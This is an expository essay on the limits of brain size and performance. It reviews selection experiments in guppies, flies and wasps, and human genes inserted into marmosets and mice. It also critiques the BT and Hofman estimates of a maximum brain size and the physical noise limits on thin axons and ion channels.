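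A shorter lifespan in a safe tank may matter little in a stream where predators kill most fish young. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* even found a survival advantage for large-brained females living with predators, though none for large-brained males. Male guppies are brightly coloured, and being easy to see may outweigh any benefit of intelligence. The fitness-optimal brain size for a guppy probably depends on sex, food and the number of predators nearby, but nobody has added up the gains and losses over whole lives in the wild.

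### Were the large-brained guppies smarter than ordinary ones?

Most of these tests compare guppies bred for large brains with guppies bred for small ones. A difference between them could mean that the large-brained fish became smarter, that the small-brained fish became less smart, or both. The same problem affects estimates of the drawbacks of larger brains. A large-brained female with 19% fewer young than a small-brained female might have only slightly fewer than an unselected one.

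Two mate-choice experiments did include unselected fish, and neither found that large-brained fish did better than them. In *Female brain size affects the assessment of male attractiveness during mate choice* (2017), both large-brained and unselected females strongly preferred males with attractive colours, while small-brained females had no preference. Tests of colour vision and of gene activity in the eye suggested that the small-brained females could see the colours. The smaller brain seems to have removed an ability that ordinary guppies have.

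The other experiment tested males, which benefit from choosing larger females because larger females produce more young. In *Selection for relative brain size affects context-dependent male preference*, Corral-López, Kotrschal and Kolm presented males with pairs of females that differed in length by about 6%, 12% or 25%. All three groups of males preferred the larger female overall, and brain size made no difference to how well they told the females apart. Large-brained males again resembled unselected guppies, as the strength of the preference depended on the size difference in both groups. It did not in small-brained males.

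Science News' *Female guppies with bigger brains pick more attractive guys* notes that the difference in brain size between the lines, about 13%, is within the range biologists find in the wild. The guppy experiments are therefore strong evidence that selection can change brain size quickly and that larger brains have drawbacks, but weaker evidence that guppies could become smarter than they now are.

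### Insects that learn better than normal

In 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported breeding fruit flies for their ability to learn where to lay eggs. In each generation, the researchers gave flies a choice of two fruit-flavoured jellies, one containing quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. Some hours later, they offered both flavours without quinine and raised the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour to avoid therefore left more descendants.

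The selection lasted for 51 generations. The selected flies were markedly better than unselected flies at avoiding the flavour that had been bitter from about the fifteenth generation onward. They also did better with flavours their ancestors had never met, so they had not simply inherited a dislike of one fruit. In further tests, they learned faster and remembered for longer. Mery and Kawecki selected for performance, not brain size, so this tests "better" brains more than bigger ones.

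In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that when food was short, larvae from the selected populations competed less well than unselected larvae against larvae of another strain. Only adults use the selected skill, because larvae do not lay eggs. Growing a nervous system that would later learn well seems to have put the larvae at a disadvantage, whether or not they ever used it.

Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning Ability and Longevity* that selection for learning also shortened adult flies' lives, by 15% on average compared with unselected populations. Conversely, flies that other selection had made long-lived learned almost 40% less well than normal early in life, although the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reported that flies selected for survival on poor food also learned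 less well.

The reverse experiments make the trade-off much more convincing. Breeding a small population for one trait can accidentally damage others, for instance by making harmful mutations common. This might explain why flies bred for learning live shorter lives, but it less easily explains why flies bred for long life or for survival on poor food become worse at learning.

Other selection experiments have found smaller or more complicated costs. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps, whose young feed on other insects, that were bred to learn fast. The fast learners lived as long as unselected wasps, stored as much fat and had as many offspring. But once the researchers stopped selecting for learning, the wasps' learning ability gradually fell back towards its original level. This suggests that slower learners left slightly more descendants for some reason the researchers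 had not measured.

*The quick are the dead* mentions roundworms as another case. Males bred to learn smells better were less active and survived less well but sired more offspring, so survival alone may be a misleading measure of how better learning affected their fitness. The article is mainly about pheasants in the wild, where the birds that were slowest to change a learned habit lived longest. This is only a correlation, and some other trait, such as boldness, may have put the quicker birds in danger.

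Breeding improved the flies' and wasps' abilities without any new kind of cell or body plan, so natural selection must have left them below their design ceilings. How far below is unknown, because researchers selected for one sort of learning and stopped long before they had exhausted every possible improvement. We also can't assume that the same is true of people. A fruit fly has roughly 140,000 neurons, and in a human brain, longer nerve fibres or the share of the brain they occupy might prevent improvements that are easy in a fly.

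### Larger cortices from human DNA

Experiments on mammals are closer to the human case. In a 1970 experiment cited by Boussard and colleagues, mice bred for heavier brains learned a reversed task better than mice bred for lighter ones. As with the guppies, the comparison was between two selected groups. More recently, researchers have inserted human genetic sequences that affect the growth of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, memory and planning.

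One of these sequences is ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans. It increases the number of certain stem cells in the developing cortex, and these cells then produce more neurons. In 2020 Michael Heide, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported putting the gene into marmosets, small monkeys with an almost smooth cortex. The fetuses developed a larger cortex with more neurons in its upper layers, and folds began to appear. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, partly because they could not predict how the gene would affect a monkey's mind. They therefore measured no behaviour, and it is unknown whether the larger cortex would have made the adults smarter, disabled them or made no obvious difference.

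In 2021 Huttner's group reported that mice with the same gene kept their larger cortex into adulthood and had more flexible memories, adjusting better when what they had learned no longer applied. The mice were also less anxious, which complicates the result, since a calmer animal may explore more and so do better in a memory test without remembering better. Still, the study is some evidence that extra cortex can be useful to a mouse, and unlike most of the guppy tests, it used ordinary animals for comparison.

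HARE5 is an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that controls how active a gene is. Humans and chimpanzees have slightly different versions of it. In 2025 Debra Silver's group at Duke University reported that mice with the human version grew a larger cortex with more neurons. Recordings from living mice also showed that regions of the cortex acted more independently of one another. The main results concerned anatomy and brain activity, so they don't show whether the mice were better at learning or solving problems.

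A few changes to DNA can evidently enlarge a mammal's cortex, so the small cortices of marmosets and mice are not the largest their neurons could form. This is evidence about the design ceiling for size, and the 2021 mice may also offer slight evidence about the ceiling for ability. It is not evidence about the fitness optimum. Researchers would have to follow the animals through their whole lives, in roughly natural conditions, and count their young to learn about that. These experiments also can't show how a human brain would respond to further growth, because ARHGAP11B and the human version of HARE5 are already part of human development. Adding them to a mouse reproduces only a small part of our evolutionary past.

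### Evolving brains in a computer

Computer simulations allow researchers to set the energy cost of a brain and watch thousands of generations evolve. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026), in *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, evolved small artificial neural networks that searched for food on a grid of 100 squares. The colour of a square showed whether the food there was edible or poisonous, and each network could learn the colours during its life. Eating good food gained one unit of energy and eating poison lost one. At every step the network also paid for its size:

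energy used per step = 0.01 × current size ÷ starting size

Size here means the number of connections plus the number of processing units, excluding inputs. Each round lasted 100 steps, so a network of the starting size used one food item's worth of energy per round, and a network twice as large used two.

The researchers wanted to know why birds in changeable environments often have large brains. Under the cognitive buffer hypothesis, changeable conditions favour larger brains because intelligence helps animals cope. Alternatively, large brains may evolve where life is easy and then help animals move into harder places. The researchers evolved populations of 150 networks for 1,100 generations. Some populations lived from the start in a world where the colours changed with the seasons, while others first evolved in a world where the colours stayed the same. In half of the experiments, each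 season always had the same colours, and in the rest, the colours changed unpredictably with every new season.

Seasonal change alone tended to make networks smaller. Networks that first evolved in a stable world also shrank once the seasons began, but in most comparisons they still ended up larger than networks that had always lived with change. They found more food than those networks when the seasons were unpredictable, but had no detectable advantage when the seasons were predictable. Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that large brains probably came first and helped animals to colonise changeable places.

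Populations facing the same seasons and energy demands evolved networks of different sizes. The smaller networks had not reached a limit on size or foraging ability, because larger networks that foraged better evolved under the same rules. They may have been stuck at a local optimum, where small additions used more energy than they brought in. Or the smaller networks may have been fitter overall, because the comparison of food collected leaves out the energy each network used to support its size. The larger networks had also been shrinking since the seasons began, so the difference might have disappeared with more generations.

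## What do the calculations of a maximum brain size show?

Breeding experiments cannot test a brain larger than any that has evolved, so claims about a maximum brain size depend on calculation. Many claims that humans are near the limit rest on two calculations. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, engineers at the British telecommunications company BT, modelled the brain as a signalling network and asked how quickly it could respond. Michel Hofman, a Dutch neuroscientist, measured how the parts of primate brains grow relative to one another and extended the trend to larger brains. Both calculations put the design ceiling at two to three times the volume of the human brain.

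### Could a larger brain stay cool?

Cochrane and colleagues first considered whether heat limits brain size. They assumed that the brain gives off about 50 watts, more than three times Hofman's figure of 15. Blood carries most of this heat away, and larger lungs or more skin could cool as much blood as necessary. The limit therefore depended on whether enough blood could flow through a larger brain.

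Blood vessels branch like a tree, so the engineers modeled a brain of twice the volume by joining two brains and adding a wider artery and vein to serve both. Each new level of branching requires extra pressure to overcome drag, but only about 63% as much as the level before it. The smallest vessels require about 2.7 kilopascals, so the total can never exceed about 7.2 kilopascals, however large the brain becomes. This is less than the roughly 13 kilopascals that a human heart produces.

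The space that blood vessels take up is a tighter constraint. In the model, blood's share of the brain doubles whenever the brain's radius doubles, so three doublings would raise it from about one fourteenth to just over half. The brain would then have 512 times its present volume, and there would still be more than 200 times as much tissue left for neurons as there is now.

Cochrane and colleagues concluded that heat alone would probably not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present diameter, although blood vessels would crowd out other tissue before then. Hofman cites this estimate when he argues that heat and metabolism do not set the limit, but gives it as ten times the brain's present size. Ten times the diameter would be a thousand times the volume, so the original heat limit is much higher than his wording suggests.

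### How quickly could a brain respond?

The engineers measured intelligence in memory comparisons per second. To calculate this, they treated each synapse as a unit of memory and required every signal to be able to reach all the synapses. Under these assumptions, a brain's performance depends on how long a signal takes to spread through it.

Signals spend part of this time crossing synapses, at about 2 milliseconds each, and the rest travelling along axons. Myelinated axons carry signals at about 10 metres per second, so a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross a brain 10 centimetres wide.

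The number of connections affects both delays. If each unit connects to I others, a signal can reach I units in one step, I² in two and so on. Reaching all M units therefore takes:

steps = log M ÷ log I

For 10¹⁵ synapses with 10,000 connections each, this gives 15 ÷ 4, or about four steps. Having more connections reduces the number of steps, but it also requires more axons, which make the brain wider and the journey longer. Cochrane and colleagues compared three cases:

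| Connections per unit | Steps | Time at synapses | Width of brain | Time to cross brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (human) | 4 | 10 ms | 10 cm | 10 ms |
| 10¹⁵ (every unit to every other) | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 10,000 ms |

The sparsely connected brain responds in about a tenth of a second, and the fully connected one in ten seconds. In the human brain the two delays are about equal, and each lasts roughly as long as a nerve impulse. The engineers took this as a sign that the human brain is close to the best compromise.

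The widths in the table are rough. The engineers' rule that volume grows with the number of axons would give about 0.6 centimetres and 460 metres for the two extreme cases, though the contrast with the human brain would remain. The engineers also give the number of synapses as 10¹⁴ in one place and 10¹⁵ in another, but this hardly changes the result because the formula uses logarithms. Their more serious error is putting white matter at 90% of the brain, when Hofman puts it at about 35%. This matters because signals in unmyelinated grey matter travel at only about 1 metre per second.

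Another problem with the idea of a best compromise is that equal delays do not give the shortest total delay. Suppose each unit had 1,000 connections instead of 10,000. A signal would need five steps, which would take 10 milliseconds at the synapses. The brain would have a tenth as many axons, so by the engineers' rule it would be about 4.6 centimetres wide and take 4.6 milliseconds to cross. The total is about 15 milliseconds, compared with about 18 for the human brain before rounding. Taken literally, these formulas favour a brain a tenth the size of ours. I doubt anyone would accept this result, which suggests that response time leaves out much of what makes a large brain useful.

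### What would the extra volume be for?

A brain can also respond faster if its axons are wider, but wider axons take up more room. The engineers assumed that doubling the speed of a myelinated axon requires four times the volume. If the whole brain grows fourfold in volume, its width increases by a factor of the cube root of four, or about 1.59. Signals then travel twice as fast over 1.59 times the distance, so the brain works only about 25% faster.

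In this calculation, all the extra volume goes into wider axons, and the brain gains no synapses. Yet by the engineers' definition, a brain can also become more intelligent by having more memory to compare. If a brain of twice the volume had twice as many synapses and axons of the same speed, a signal would take 1.26 times as long to cross it. The brain would react more slowly, but it would compare 2 ÷ 1.26, or 1.59, times as much memory per second. Longer axons would use up some of the new space. If the brain consisted entirely of axons that lengthened in proportion to its width, the gain would fall from 59% to about 26%, but it would not disappear at any size.

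Cochrane and colleagues next allowed for blood vessels, and the gain from wider axons fell to 15%. At eight times the present volume, they found a loss of 12%. This loss seems to result from a mistake. Their earlier calculation doubles blood's share with each doubling of the brain's *radius*. A brain of eight times the volume has twice the radius, so the share would rise from 7% to 14%. Here they double it with each doubling of the *volume*, which would raise it to 56%. Using 14% would turn the loss into a gain.

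### How far below the maximum are we?

The engineers plotted processing ability for axon speeds from 1 to 400 metres per second and for 2 to 100,000 connections per unit, and found a broad plateau. The human brain's processing ability was 20–30% below the optimum, which occurred at about twice the present brain volume.

In their conclusion, however, they put the human brain "within 10 - 20%" of its absolute maximum and do not explain the difference. The conclusion refers to the maximum before we suffer "anatomical and/or mental deficiencies and disabilities", so they may have lowered the figure to allow for the dangers of a larger head. They mention that a larger brain would suffer badly from shock when the head speeds up or slows down suddenly, but they offer no calculation of this and had earlier set shock aside as apparently the least important constraint.

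A brain that is 20–30% below the maximum could improve by 25–43%, since 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43.

Cochrane and colleagues defend the result by pointing out that a flat plateau makes precise inputs less important. If doubling the volume changes performance only slightly, an error in axon conduction speed will not change the conclusion much. This is a fair answer to doubts about individual numbers, but it doesn't help if the model has the wrong structure, for example because it holds the number of synapses constant.

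They also argued that genetic engineering could not improve the brain's processing tenfold, because axons, synapses, nerve impulses and cooling would all have to improve at once. This is persuasive for a tenfold gain, but smaller gains need fewer simultaneous improvements. Halving just the delay at synapses would reduce the total delay from 20 milliseconds to 15, making the brain a third faster.

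### From BT to the newspapers

The BT research reached the newspapers in January 1997 through an article in New Scientist. *The limits of intelligence* (Arthur, 1997), in The Independent, said that the brain had "virtually reached its evolutionary limits" and could improve its data processing by 20% at most. Reuters' *Brain Not Evolving Any Time Soon* (1997) said that humans would not get smarter soon. Neither story mentioned the engineers' narrow definition of intelligence, or that the best brain in their model was about twice the size of ours.

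Reuters quoted Chris Winter as saying that "there is no incremental improvement path available to the brain", which describes a local optimum. But if the best brain has twice the present volume and performance rises smoothly up to that size, the model predicts that small increases in size should help a little.

In the same story, Robert Barton, a biological anthropologist at the University of Durham, objected that new brain structures could evolve, or existing ones could specialise, in ways that increase intelligence. He also doubted that processing information has to involve the whole brain. This is an important challenge to the model because the time a signal takes to cross the whole brain has little effect on a task that needs only one region, and a larger brain could add specialised regions without slowing down the old ones.

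### Hofman's estimate from primate brains

Hofman relied less on assumed signal speeds and more on anatomy. Across monkeys, apes and humans, he found that the volume of cortical grey matter is almost proportional to brain volume, scaling as brain volume to the power 0.985. White matter grows faster, with an exponent of 1.241. When brain volume doubles, grey matter grows by a factor of 1.98 and white matter by a factor of 2.36.

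White matter grows faster because larger brains need more and longer connections. If each of U units had a separate fibre to every other unit, there would be U × (U − 1) fibres, and doubling the units would roughly quadruple the fibres. Most of this growth doesn't occur in real brains because each region connects to only some of the others. Even so, the human cerebrum has about six times as many myelinated axons as a rhesus monkey's but only about three times as many processing units.

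Hofman then subtracted the cortex's grey and white matter from the whole brain to find what remained for everything else, including the cerebellum and the brain stem:

remaining volume = V − aV^0.985 − bV^1.241

Here V is brain volume, and a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. Because one of the powers is greater than 1, white matter must eventually take over the brain. The remaining volume peaks at 366 cubic centimetres (cc) when the brain reaches 3,575 cc, and falls to zero at about 8,750 cc. The exponents and the peak are enough to reconstruct approximate values for brains of other sizes:

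| Whole brain (cc) | Cortical grey matter (cc) | White matter (cc) | Everything else (cc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 (about human) | 610 | 480 | 260 |
| 2,000 | 900 | 790 | 315 |
| 3,575 | 1,590 | 1,620 | 366 |
| 5,000 | 2,210 | 2,450 | 330 |
| 8,750 | 3,840 | 4,910 | 0 |

A brain with no room for a brain stem could not support life, so this design would certainly fail before 8,750 cc. Hofman makes the stronger claim that processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cc. He argues that a larger brain would have more cortical neurons but would be less able to integrate their activity.

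This step is an interpretation, because the equation includes volumes but no measure of processing. At the peak, the brain would have about 2.6 times as much cortical grey matter as ours, and grey matter would still be growing. Hofman also says that modern humans are at about two thirds of the maximum, but this refers to the volume of everything outside the cortex (roughly 260 cc now and 366 cc at the peak), not to intelligence.

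It is also unclear why the absolute volume of these other regions should matter more than their share of the brain. In the model, their share falls steadily, from about 34% in a monkey brain of 100 cc to 19% in humans and 10% at the supposed maximum. If their share determined how well a brain worked, humans would already be far past the best size. If the cortex did most of the useful processing, the best size could be well above 3,575 cc.

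Hofman mentions a separate estimate based on the folding of the cortex. Folding fits more cortical surface into the skull, but fibres from each fold must pass through an opening at its base to reach the white matter. According to a model by Prothero and Sundsten, the total area of these openings peaks at a brain size of 2,800 cc. Beyond that, the cortex would keep expanding while its connections to the rest of the brain became more restricted. This estimate is close enough to 3,500 cc to lend that figure some support, though it too is based on anatomy and depends on the assumption that performance follows anatomy.

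### How far can the trend be extended?

The 3,500 cc peak is about 2.6 times the average human brain volume, which is the largest in Hofman's data. Small errors in the trend become large errors when it is extended that far beyond the data.

Hofman gives the exponent for white matter as 1.241 ± 0.020. If the trend is correct for a 100 cc brain, a typical size for a monkey, and only this exponent changes, the peak falls to about 2,500 cc at 1.261 and rises to about 5,400 cc at 1.221. The calculation is therefore consistent with a peak anywhere from slightly less than twice our brain volume to about four times it, even if the trend continues.

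The peak also depends on the type of curve used. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement*, a study of monkeys and apes, also found that white matter outgrows grey matter, with an exponent of about 1.17. It compared the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, with the rest of the brain and found that the neocortex grows faster. If the neocortex grows as a fixed power of the rest of the brain, the rest never peaks. Both types of curve could fit living primates reasonably well yet give completely different predictions for a brain of 3,500 cc.

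Others who cite the result rarely mention these uncertainties. Hofman had already made the claim about "the limits of biological intelligence" in *Brain evolution in hominids* (2001), and he repeated it in his 2014 article. The biochemist Michael Denton later quoted Hofman alongside the BT engineers to support the idea that the human brain may be close to the most intelligent biological brain possible. *Why Some Life Forms Are Smarter Than Others Is Still a Mystery* (Mind Matters, 2022) concluded that, if they are right, proposals to create superhuman intelligence through genetic engineering are "doomed".

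The agreement between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not fully independent. Hofman cites the BT model for both the heat limit and the claim that its optimum is at about twice our brain volume. Neither calculation covers most of the changes that genetic engineering might make, such as a different arrangement of connections. Many people might also call a brain two or three times the volume of ours superhuman if it worked as well as either calculation allows.

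### Does the design stay the same?

Hofman accepts that new structures or greater specialisation could evolve, which would violate his assumption that brain design stays constant. But brain wiring already changes with size among the primates he studied.

*Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) compared brain scans from 14 primate species with a 350-fold range in brain size. In larger brains, fewer pairs of regions had direct connections, and long-distance connections were especially sparse, which limits the amount of wiring they need. Signals had to pass through more intermediate regions, nearby regions formed tighter clusters, and the left and right halves were less alike.

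Ardesch and colleagues also cite estimates that white matter makes up 27% of the brain in macaques and 40–41% in both chimpanzees and humans. On Hofman's curve, the share rises from about 27% in a chimpanzee to 36% in a human. The measurements use different methods, and two species are too few to establish that the share has levelled off. If it has, an extrapolation in which white matter keeps taking up more of the brain would be wrong for large brains, where it matters most.

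Sparser wiring probably makes integration harder. *Message interaction dynamics covary with brain volume across mammalian connectomes* (2025) describes simulations of messages moving through maps of real brain connections from 102 mammal species. Unlike in simpler models, the messages could interact with one another on the way. On average, fewer messages survived in larger brains, and brain volume accounted for 58.5% of the variation in survival between species. This supports the idea that integration gets harder as brains grow. But message survival was lowest in chimpanzees, which are among the more intelligent mammals, so it can't be a simple measure of ability, possibly because large brains do more with the messages that arrive.

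The amount of wiring a brain needs also depends on the kind of brain. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) found that white matter grows much faster in rodents than in primates as the cortex gains neurons. Later papers that cite it give exponents of about 2.01 for rodents and 1.08 for primates. Doubling the number of neurons would then quadruple the white matter in a rodent but only slightly more than double it in a primate. Someone who had studied only rodents and assumed that brain design stays constant could easily have put the maximum number of neurons far below the human number.

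Whales and elephants have brains larger than Hofman's maximum, the largest weighing about 10 and 6 kilograms respectively, according to Mind Matters. They are not primates, so they don't contradict a limit on the primate design, but they do show that a mammal's brain can exceed 3,500 cc without becoming mostly wiring. White matter in whale and elephant brains approaches 80% of the volume of grey matter, whereas on Hofman's curve a primate brain of similar size would have more white matter than grey. The BT engineers took whales and dolphins as a sign that humans are near the limit of *efficient* brain power, but they had no measurement of how efficiently a whale thinks.

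### Changes of architecture

Werbos and Wack argue in *Beyond scaling* (2026) that mammal brains have advanced more through changes in architecture than through growth. They describe four designs, found in rodents, non-human primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins), and claim that no lineage moved from one design to another "by adding more of the same".

According to Werbos and Wack, primates coped with larger brains partly by reducing the share of neurons with long-distance connections. Primates also gained mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Werbos and Wack suggest these cells let primates learn by watching others.

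In humans, the neurons themselves changed. A neuron's electrical signals depend on ion channels, which are protein gates in its membrane. Werbos and Wack cite measurements from one type of cortical neuron in ten mammal species, whose brain sizes range over a factor of 14,000. In nine species, larger neurons had more channels per unit area of membrane, which kept the total capacity for electrical current about the same in each cubic millimetre of cortex. Neurons in the tenth species, humans, had far fewer channels than expected from this pattern. Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy saved may have gone into long-distance connections.

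The cortex of whales and dolphins lacks the layer that receives most incoming signals in land mammals, and it is thinner and more folded than ours. A pilot whale's neocortex has about 37 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the human cerebral cortex.

The anatomical differences are much better supported than the theory built on them. Nobody has measured how the saved energy was spent or recorded activity inside a whale's brain during complex behaviour. Werbos and Wack also decline to rank the intelligence of the four groups, so a different architecture need not be a better one. But the human ion channels alone are a serious problem for the assumption that brain design stays constant. A calculation based on the nine other species would have predicted the wrong energy use for a human neuron, and the extrapolation to 3,500 cc starts from the human brain.

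The design ceiling covers adjustments to the brain as well as enlargement. Hofman's 3,500 cc is at most an estimate of how far enlargement alone could go. The BT model allows for some adjustment by varying axon width and the number of connections, but it leaves out changes in how regions specialise or what a single neuron can compute. Adjustments also have limits. For example, axons cannot become much thinner without random electrical noise corrupting their signals. Neither model calculates how much reorganisation could achieve within those limits.

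### Could either ceiling have stopped human brain growth?

If processing ability peaks at two or three times our brain volume, the peak cannot explain why our brains stopped at their present size, because slightly larger brains would still have been slightly better. Hofman also rules out heat, metabolism and the pelvis as limits. Without some other disadvantage to larger brains, selection should have continued towards 3,500 cc.

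The BT model offers a better defence, because on a plateau most of the benefit arrives well before the peak. Doubling the brain for a gain of 25–43% might not be worth the extra energy and time. Selection could then stop favouring larger brains far short of the maximum, even if each increase in size required only a little more of both.

I think this is the most useful way to read the engineers' result, but it makes the calculation part of a fitness-based explanation. The shape of the performance curve shows how much ability another 100 cc would add, while food, growth and survival determine whether that addition would lead to more offspring. The defence also depends on a 25–43% gain in memory comparisons being nearly worthless, and nobody has measured how such a gain would affect reasoning or the number of surviving children.

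A flat plateau also can't show that other designs would bring little improvement, because it only describes the effect of widening axons and changing the number of connections in a brain that otherwise works the same way. Hofman considers better neural organisation, signal processing and cooling, but dismisses the combination as biologically unrealistic because of the trade-offs between them. Improving everything at once may be unrealistic, but human neurons and primate wiring both seem to avoid trade-offs that constrained other mammals. Ruling out another such change would require showing that neurons themselves are close to a limit, whatever the size of the brain.

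## How close are neurons to the limits set by physics?

Neither brain-size calculation rules out better neurons. A physical limit on how small, fast or reliable neurons can be would constrain brains of every size and layout. Douglas Fox made the best-known case for such a limit in a 2011 Scientific American article, which drew on interviews with neuroscientists and physicists.

Fox considered the obvious ways to improve a brain and found a drawback to each. Larger brains and thicker axons use more energy and space, and signals in a larger brain have to travel farther. Smaller neurons would fit in the same skull in greater numbers, but their signals are unreliable.

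### Why thin axons misfire

A neuron's signal, or spike, is a brief change in the voltage across its membrane. It begins when enough ion channels open and let sodium ions flow in. The change in voltage opens more channels further along, so the spike travels down the axon.

Ion channels are so small that random heat motion can open or close them. A change in voltage only alters the probability that a given channel is open. Simon Laughlin, the Cambridge neuroscientist, compares a channel to a valve with a spring. A stiffer spring would make random openings rarer, but the neuron would need more energy to open the valve to signal.

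When an axon has many channels, the accidents mostly average out. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the size of the random variation in current relative to the average current:

relative noise = √((1 − p) ÷ (N × p))

Here N is the number of channels and p is the probability that each is open. If p is one half, the noise is 1% with 10,000 channels, 10% with 100 and about 32% with 10.

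Thin axons have fewer channels, and each channel has a larger effect on the voltage. A voltage change spreads along an axon for a distance proportional to the square root of the axon's diameter, and the circumference is proportional to the diameter. The area of membrane the change reaches is therefore proportional to the diameter to the power 1.5. Halving the diameter cuts the number of channels in that area by a factor of about 2.8, and one open channel shifts the voltage about 2.8 times as much. In a thin enough axon, one channel opening by accident can start a false spike.

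In 2005 Aldo Faisal, John White and Laughlin calculated how thin an axon could be. Recording from very fine axons is difficult, so they simulated the random behaviour of the channels in a computer. False spikes became significant, at more than one every 50 seconds, when the diameter fell to between 150 and 300 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a result quoted in *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) gives the diameter at which communication breaks down as 80 to 100 nanometres, about the size of the thinnest known axons.

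These figures conflict with Laughlin's statement in Fox's article that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres. In the papers, false spikes are only starting to appear at that size. This matters because the space an axon takes up is proportional to the square of its diameter, so an axon of 90 nanometres needs a quarter of the space of one of 180 nanometres.

Fox also reports that the brain's smallest axons probably produce about six false spikes per second, and that slightly thinner axons would produce more than 100. Many cortical neurons send fewer than six real spikes per second, so if their axons produced six false ones, most of the spikes they carried would be false.

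### How much room is left?

Faisal and Laughlin also found that noise affects axons well above the minimum size. In a simulated squid axon 200 nanometres wide, false spikes appeared about once a second, and the timing of real spikes became less precise as they travelled. After two millimetres, each spike carried about 2.6 bits of information instead of 3.5. But fewer than 1% of spikes failed to arrive, even in the thinnest axons, because once a spike starts, it opens so many channels that a few failures make little difference.

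The results did not depend much on the details. When Faisal and Laughlin varied the temperature, channel density and several other properties by 50% in either direction, the simulated axons either showed the same kinds of noise, became too noisy to use or stopped producing spikes. This makes the minimum diameter fairly convincing for axons with channels like the known ones.

It is less clear that the brain has reached the limits set by physics. The thinnest axons are nearly as thin as they can be, and Castelvecchi, in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, suggests that this is true of axons in general. But the fine axon branches that connect neighbouring cortical neurons average about 300 nanometres in diameter, which is around three times the minimum and gives them around nine times the minimum cross-section. Many of them could be thinner and still work, although they would be noisier and slower.

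Cell bodies also have a minimum size, about 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in the 2005 simulations. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that simulated compartments less than 5 micrometres wide produced more than 10 false spikes per second. They also seemed too small to hold the mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell with energy) needed to power so many spikes.

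A better channel might allow smaller neurons, but channels face a limit of their own. A channel responds to the voltage created by nearby ions, and these ions move at random. Betancourt and Machta (2026), in *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, calculated how accurately a channel could detect voltage if it worked by sensing the charge around it:

error = V₀ ÷ √(measuring time in nanoseconds)

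V₀ is about 900 millivolts for a sensor one nanometre wide and 180 millivolts for one five nanometres wide. Detecting a change of 10 millivolts, as real channels do, therefore takes at least 8,100 nanoseconds (90²) with the narrow sensor and 324 nanoseconds (18²) with the wide one. In laboratory measurements, single channels respond to such changes in about 100,000 nanoseconds, but channels in the fastest axons must respond in less than 10,000 nanoseconds.

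Betancourt and Machta conclude that real channels are within about a factor of ten of the bound. The match is close only if the sensor is a small part of the channel. If the whole channel acts as the sensor, the laboratory response is about 300 times slower than the bound. They also could not rule out a channel that detects the electric field in another way that avoids this kind of noise.

A neuron can improve its accuracy by combining the responses of many channels, but this improvement is limited because some random voltage changes affect the whole cell at once. Betancourt and Machta calculated how densely channels must be packed before adding more brings little benefit. For fast signals, this density was between 100 and 10,000 channels per square micrometre. Neurons have hundreds per square micrometre where they need to respond fastest, so they may already be getting most of the available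 information.

### Why faster axons are so expensive

In an axon without myelin, a spike's speed is proportional to the square root of the axon's diameter. This is because the voltage change at the front of the spike spreads ahead over a distance proportional to that square root, while the membrane takes about the same time to respond at any diameter. Doubling the diameter therefore multiplies the speed by about 1.4. It also doubles the area of the membrane, so about twice as many ions flow in and the neuron needs about twice as much energy to pump them out.

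| Increase in speed | Increase in width | Increase in energy per spike | Increase in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 times | 4 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Thicker axons can make a brain slower. Suppose that a piece of tissue consists entirely of unmyelinated axons. Making them thick enough to double their signal speed would make the tissue at least 16 times as large in volume and at least 2.5 times as wide, so signals would take at least a quarter longer to cross it.

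Doubling the speed of a myelinated axon takes about four times the volume, as in the BT engineers' model, compared with 16 times for an unmyelinated one. Squid have no myelin, and some of their axons are up to a millimetre wide.

More direct routes between brain regions could also speed up communication without faster axons. Fox describes a 2009 study led by Martijn van den Heuvel, which found that people whose brain regions communicated through fewer intermediate regions tended to have higher IQs. Another study, of 29 people, found that those with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory. Both results are correlations, but they suggest that the brain's layout affects intelligence, and the square-root rule doesn't determine which layout is best.

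### Limits on neurons and limits on matter

Even Laughlin, who helped calculate the noise limits, expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit on brain function. Fox said much the same in Scientific American's *How Physics Limits Intelligence* (2011), a podcast about his article. He compared the limit to holding a hand over a barbecue, where the pain keeps increasing but there is no fixed moment at which one has to pull away. He also said that humans need not be at the highest level neurons allow. In his account, brains stop improving when the extra energy they use makes the animal worse at surviving in other ways, which is a fitness optimum.

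The noise limits concern the design ceiling, because they apply to devices that send signals by moving ions through protein channels in warm salt water. An electrical wire has no ion channels, so the minimum width of 80 nanometres does not apply to it. Fox notes that computer chips already had 22-nanometre transistors, the switches that process signals, in 2011. Transistors have noise problems too, and engineers expected trouble at around 10 nanometres. The trade-off between noise and energy is general, but it produces different limits in different materials.

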